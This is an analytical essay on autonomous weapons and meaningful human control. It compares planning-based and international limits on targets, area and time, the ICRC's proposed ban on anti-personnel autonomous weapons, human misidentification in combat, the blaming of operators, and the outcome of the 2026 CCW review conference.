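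But planners can be wrong too. The staff who prepared the strike on the school in Minab had time but still relied on an outdated database entry. Deveraux's checklist would have helped only if it had made someone ask when an analyst last confirmed the entry.

Deveraux also defines control too broadly. A commander who launches a search munition decides that it may attack something in the area but does not choose the target. By Deveraux's definition, the commander would still be in control even if the sensor failed a minute after launch.

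### Limits on targets, place and time

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report for the ICRC and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) first point out that a commander who uses an autonomous weapon does not choose or know the specific target, the moment or the exact place of the strike, because something in the surroundings triggers the weapon. The ICRC made the same point in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), warning that users probably won't know who or what the weapon will hit.

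Boulanin and colleagues conclude that armed forces need to combine three kinds of control. The table's last column lists failures like those in the earlier cases.

| Control over | Examples | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon | Limits on target type, area and duration; a way to deactivate it | A navigation fault takes the weapon outside its area |
| The surroundings | Using it only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out during the operation | The search for civilians misses a family |
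| The weapon's actions after launch | A supervisor who can intervene | The failure is silent, or jamming cuts the link |

Limits on the weapon can protect people when the supervisor cannot. In the search munition example, halving the search area nearly halved the chance of a false target attack, even with nobody watching. But a supervisor can respond to events the planners did not foresee, such as a school bus taking a wrong turn into the area.

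Suppose each of the three kinds of control would stop 80% of wrong attacks. If they fail independently, together they let through less than 1%. But if 5% of wrong attacks come from an error in a map that all three depend on, none of the controls will stop those attacks, and the share that gets through rises to about 6%. Adding controls therefore helps much less when they share a source of information.

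Limits also have military drawbacks. The target may be just outside the permitted area, and an enemy who learns the rules can stay outside it. This is one reason Deveraux opposes sweeping restrictions. Yet he and Boulanin and colleagues agree more than their language suggests, since both would limit the types of target. They differ mainly over who sets the limits. Deveraux would leave most of them to the staff planning the mission, while Boulanin and colleagues want states to agree on limits internationally, as rules, standards or best practices.

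A commander under pressure can loosen a limit he set himself. The Israeli officers' account of Lavender suggests how much checks can weaken in wartime. An international rule would make such limits harder to loosen, though only for states that accepted and enforced it.

### Weapons that target people

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC now asks states to ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence triggers, or whose target profile represents a person. It would limit all other autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships.

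The restriction on objects deals with searches that go out of date. A tank has no civilian use, but the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary use. A weapon that had learned to treat the bus as a target might hit it after the soldiers had left.

A person's status can change much faster. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands still has the same uniform and body heat, so software that recognizes only those would miss the surrender that protects him. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon that targets people would not pose a significant risk of killing civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces would adopt such weapons, and that armed groups, criminals or terrorists would get hold of them.

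There is also a moral argument. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), an article on the ICRC's law and policy blog, calls for a ban and states the principle in its title. Anyone who accepts that principle without exception would find such a weapon unacceptable even if its error rate were lower.

An objection to the ICRC's wording is that it allows a weapon to pick out a tank by itself, because the target profile represents a vehicle, even though the attack may kill everyone inside. Treating vehicles differently from people makes sense if the aim is to prevent mistakes, since a tank is easier to identify than a fighter in a crowd, but it is much harder to defend if a machine's choice to kill is wrong in itself.

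The proposed ban would clearly cover the Ukrainian test in which drones reportedly searched an area for soldiers to attack. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia is a harder case. A petrol station is not military by nature, so the second rule would forbid software from selecting one as a target. But the operators reportedly chose the station themselves, so they could argue that the rule did not apply.

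### Mistakes that people already make

The case against relying on a human to decide when to fire is strong. In Afghanistan, misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by American forces. In an area with daily attacks, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. After a firefight, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. Friendly fire accounted for 17% of American casualties during the major combat operations in Iraq in 2003. Humans were making decisions in these operations, so a rule requiring human approval would not have removed the danger.

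In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes making such a mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and getting closer. His snipers reported enemy movement through powerful scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. One Ranger was shot, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

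Ramos had air support, good communications and an elite unit. He trusted reports that all agreed, but their agreement may have been weaker evidence than it seemed. The intercepts showed that the enemy was near, but apparently not who was in the snipers' scopes. The machine gunners may have expected to see an enemy because the snipers had just reported one. The radar batteries near Karbala may have reinforced each other's mistake in a similar way.

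In Ramos's view, humans should keep making such decisions, although someone who favours autonomous weapons could conclude that tired men under fire should not. He thinks software that combined the sensor reports and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he wants it to inform a human rather than replace one. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But he argues that a child crouching by a street could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and that telling these apart takes judgement that AI structurally cannot supply.

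His story shows how a person can misread consistent evidence and why an independent check would be useful, but it cannot show what software will never be able to do. That claim concerns a fast-changing technology and needs to be tested on streets like the one he describes.

Experience in Afghanistan also suggests that better planning can reduce civilian casualties without replacing anyone. From 2009, the international force there changed how it planned operations. Among other things, staff watched an area beforehand to learn what normal civilian life looked like, so that soldiers had fewer judgements to make under fire. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent loss of mission effectiveness.

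Deveraux's side can fairly cite this improvement as evidence that early planning protects people. Boulanin and colleagues' side can cite it too, since the planners were partly controlling the surroundings in which soldiers used force. The improvement shows that control at the trigger is a poor substitute for earlier control, but it does not show that a force could safely remove soldiers, because they still made the final decisions.

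Some governments go further and say that autonomous weapons would reduce harm. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that these weapons could significantly reduce the harmful effects of force. The United States has also argued that the proper use of autonomous functions can lower the risk to civilians. Both countries develop such weapons and have an interest in making this argument, but it is plausible. A machine does not get tired after 20 hours, and it can hold fire without fearing for its life.

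The size of the benefit would depend on how armed forces used the machine. If misidentification causes half of civilian casualties and a machine halves the number of misidentifications, total casualties fall by a quarter. If the force then carries out a third more attacks because they have become easier, at that lower risk per attack, casualties return to their original level. The Afghan figures also don't show that a machine would make fewer mistakes than soldiers. They measure the share of casualties that came from misidentification, not how often soldiers misidentified the people they saw.

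### Who takes the blame

Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. Many people want a human in charge partly so that somebody answers for a death, which is a good reason when that person had a real choice.

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that the nearest operator often takes the blame for failures he or she had little power to prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she compares the operator to the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology's reputation. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on the mistakes of the people at the controls.

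The weapons accidents partly fit her argument. The Navy held the *Gettysburg*'s captain mainly responsible for an accident to which faulty equipment also contributed. But British investigators did not single out the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado. Operators can also deserve blame, as the one in Tempe did for watching television.

Douer and Meyer's human share, which is zero for a supervisor who always follows the machine, offers a way to put a number on the operator's influence. Suppose a weapon examines 1,000 objects and reports 100 as targets, of which 50 are real. Their formula gives these results:

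| Supervisor | Attacks that go ahead | Wrong attacks | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 50 | 0% |
| Tosses a coin over every report | 50 | 25 | 35% |
| Stops every false report and no true one | 50 | 0 | 35% |

The perfect supervisor and the coin-tosser get the same score because the formula measures how much a person changes the outcome, not whether the change is for the better. A low score is therefore a useful warning that the supervisor is a formality, but a high score does not show that she protects anyone.

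The measure also describes an average over many decisions, while blame concerns a single attack. A supervisor who nearly always follows the machine has a small share, but she may still be at fault if she saw children on the screen and did nothing. If a family is missing from the machine's reports and she has only those reports to go on, she has no influence over the omission, and blaming her for it would be unfair. It is better to ask who could have discovered the fault and how hard that would have been. If a camera froze, the answer might be the commander who skipped a two-minute test or the manufacturer who left out a warning.

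Deveraux's proposal would move attention from the operator to the commander who authorized the mission. That is an improvement where the commander had more information and time than the operator. Deveraux's shared database might also reveal a fault that recurs across units, which is easy to miss in an inquiry into one captain's decisions.

### The rules after November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. Its review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the conference gave a group of government experts two years to draft an international instrument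 and postponed the decision on the instrument's legal status.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to the Reuters report *'Killer robots'* (2026) in The News International. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese article in Nihon Jiji Shimbun based on the conference documents, compares the main proposals with the result.

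| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Decision | A text whose legal status is open | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that states could revise a non-binding text as technology changed, and apply it without waiting for ratification. Russia held that existing law already covers these weapons. Supporters of a treaty answered that nobody wrote the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. The ICRC said in a statement (2026) that it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

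The conference endorsed points that the experts had agreed on in September. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, under these points states should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target, the duration and the area as appropriate, and make it possible to deactivate the weapon where feasible. The points also include measures against automation bias and the principle that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. They are close to what Boulanin and colleagues recommended, but they are not binding.

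They are also weaker than many states wanted. Austria's delegate complained in September that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. They omit the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people, as well as a widely supported ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict. Some of the drafting repeated existing law. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), an earlier draft, forbade using these weapons to attack civilians, which is already illegal with any weapon.

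States already disagree about what the agreed words mean. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to human control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia wants each state to choose its own form of control. So no new treaty rule requires a supervisor, and existing law still applies to each attack.

A binding protocol in 2028 is possible but would need consensus, so any one party could block it. In October, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the CCW's members to begin negotiations. The Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority, and some observers want states to consider negotiating outside the CCW. A treaty made outside it could go further, but would not bind the military powers that stayed out.

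Even a strong treaty might not cover some of the worst failures. The experts' definition excludes weapons when the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. It would seem to exclude the missiles that hit the school in Minab, as well as strikes on men whom Lavender had flagged and an officer had approved. In both cases, a person made the decision using a search they had not properly checked.

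### The facts in dispute

Strict limits on area and duration matter less if supervisors on real duty notice nearly all failures that set off no alarm. If they notice few, a commander should plan each mission as though it were unsupervised. The experiments with students and drivers give reasons for concern, but they don't show how often a trained crew would notice such failures.

Deveraux's approach depends heavily on whether tests predict how a weapon will behave in a place it has never searched. The ICRC doubts that users can foresee this well enough when the targets are people. Both could be right about different weapons, since test results probably carry over better between stretches of open sea than between towns.

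The argument that machines would save lives depends on how the mistakes of soldiers and machines compare when they do the same task, including their failures to notice people. Nobody has made this comparison in public. The argument also depends on whether armed forces would use a more accurate weapon to kill fewer civilians or to carry out more attacks.

The ICRC's working paper relies mainly on the danger of unlawful killing and misuse, so a weapon that reliably recognized surrender would weaken part of its case. Someone who thinks it is always wrong for a machine to choose a person to kill would still object, however low the error rate.
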